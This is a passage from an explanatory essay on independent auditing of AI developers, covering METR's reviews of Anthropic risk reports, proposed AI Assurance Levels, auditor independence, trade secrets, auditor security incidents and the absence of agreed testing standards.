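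METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of companies' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and all five concern Anthropic. This reflects which company invited reviews more than which company's reports most needed one. A developer that grants access will also receive more published criticism than one that refuses, so comparing developers by the number of problems found would penalize those that grant access. Random retests of every developer would avoid this, but would require a law or an agreement among all the companies.

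### Auditing AI companies like banks and manufacturers

Brundage and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement, in which independent auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate the companies' systems and practices against standards. The audits would cover more than test scores because an accurate score provides limited reassurance if, for example, the company's security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the model.

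They also propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, so that readers would know how much an audit could have detected. The lowest is a time-limited audit that relies considerably on what the company provides. The highest would be continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The levels are useful because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from a two-week reading of documents to months of testing.

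Auditors might not be independent if the developers paid them, as financial auditors' clients do. METR avoids this by taking donations and refusing payment, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. But auditors also face other pressures. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, then received and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. An auditor has a reason to be cautious if the developer can choose not to invite it back, even if it charges nothing. Letting a regulator appoint auditors, and paying them from a levy on all developers, would probably help more than banning fees.

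Trade secrets are a harder problem. Financial auditors handle them by reading the confidential documents and publishing only an opinion. This approach sometimes works in AI too. For example, METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged its redactions justified on balance. In the November case, however, the most persuasive evidence was also the most valuable to competitors. A second evaluator could examine the redacted material and publish only whether it agreed with METR. The public would then have two judgments to rely on instead of one, which is an improvement, but it still couldn't see the evidence.

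Access also creates security risks. An auditor with secrets from several developers would be an attractive target for thieves and foreign governments. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own computers and taking away only their conclusions, but they then depend on the developer for their tools.

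The lack of agreed standards may be the most serious objection for now. A financial auditor can tell a client that its accounts break a specific rule, but an AI auditor often has only a professional opinion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size and framing. No standard existed for such surveys, and none existed for how many attempts a model should get on a cyber test or how hard testers must try to overcome refusals.

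Standards can develop through practice, as they did in accounting, so the lack of them is a weak reason to postpone audits altogether. Until they exist, early auditors should report exactly what they tested and how, instead of issuing a simple pass. Some of the missing standards may arrive soon. The British government expects AISI to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.
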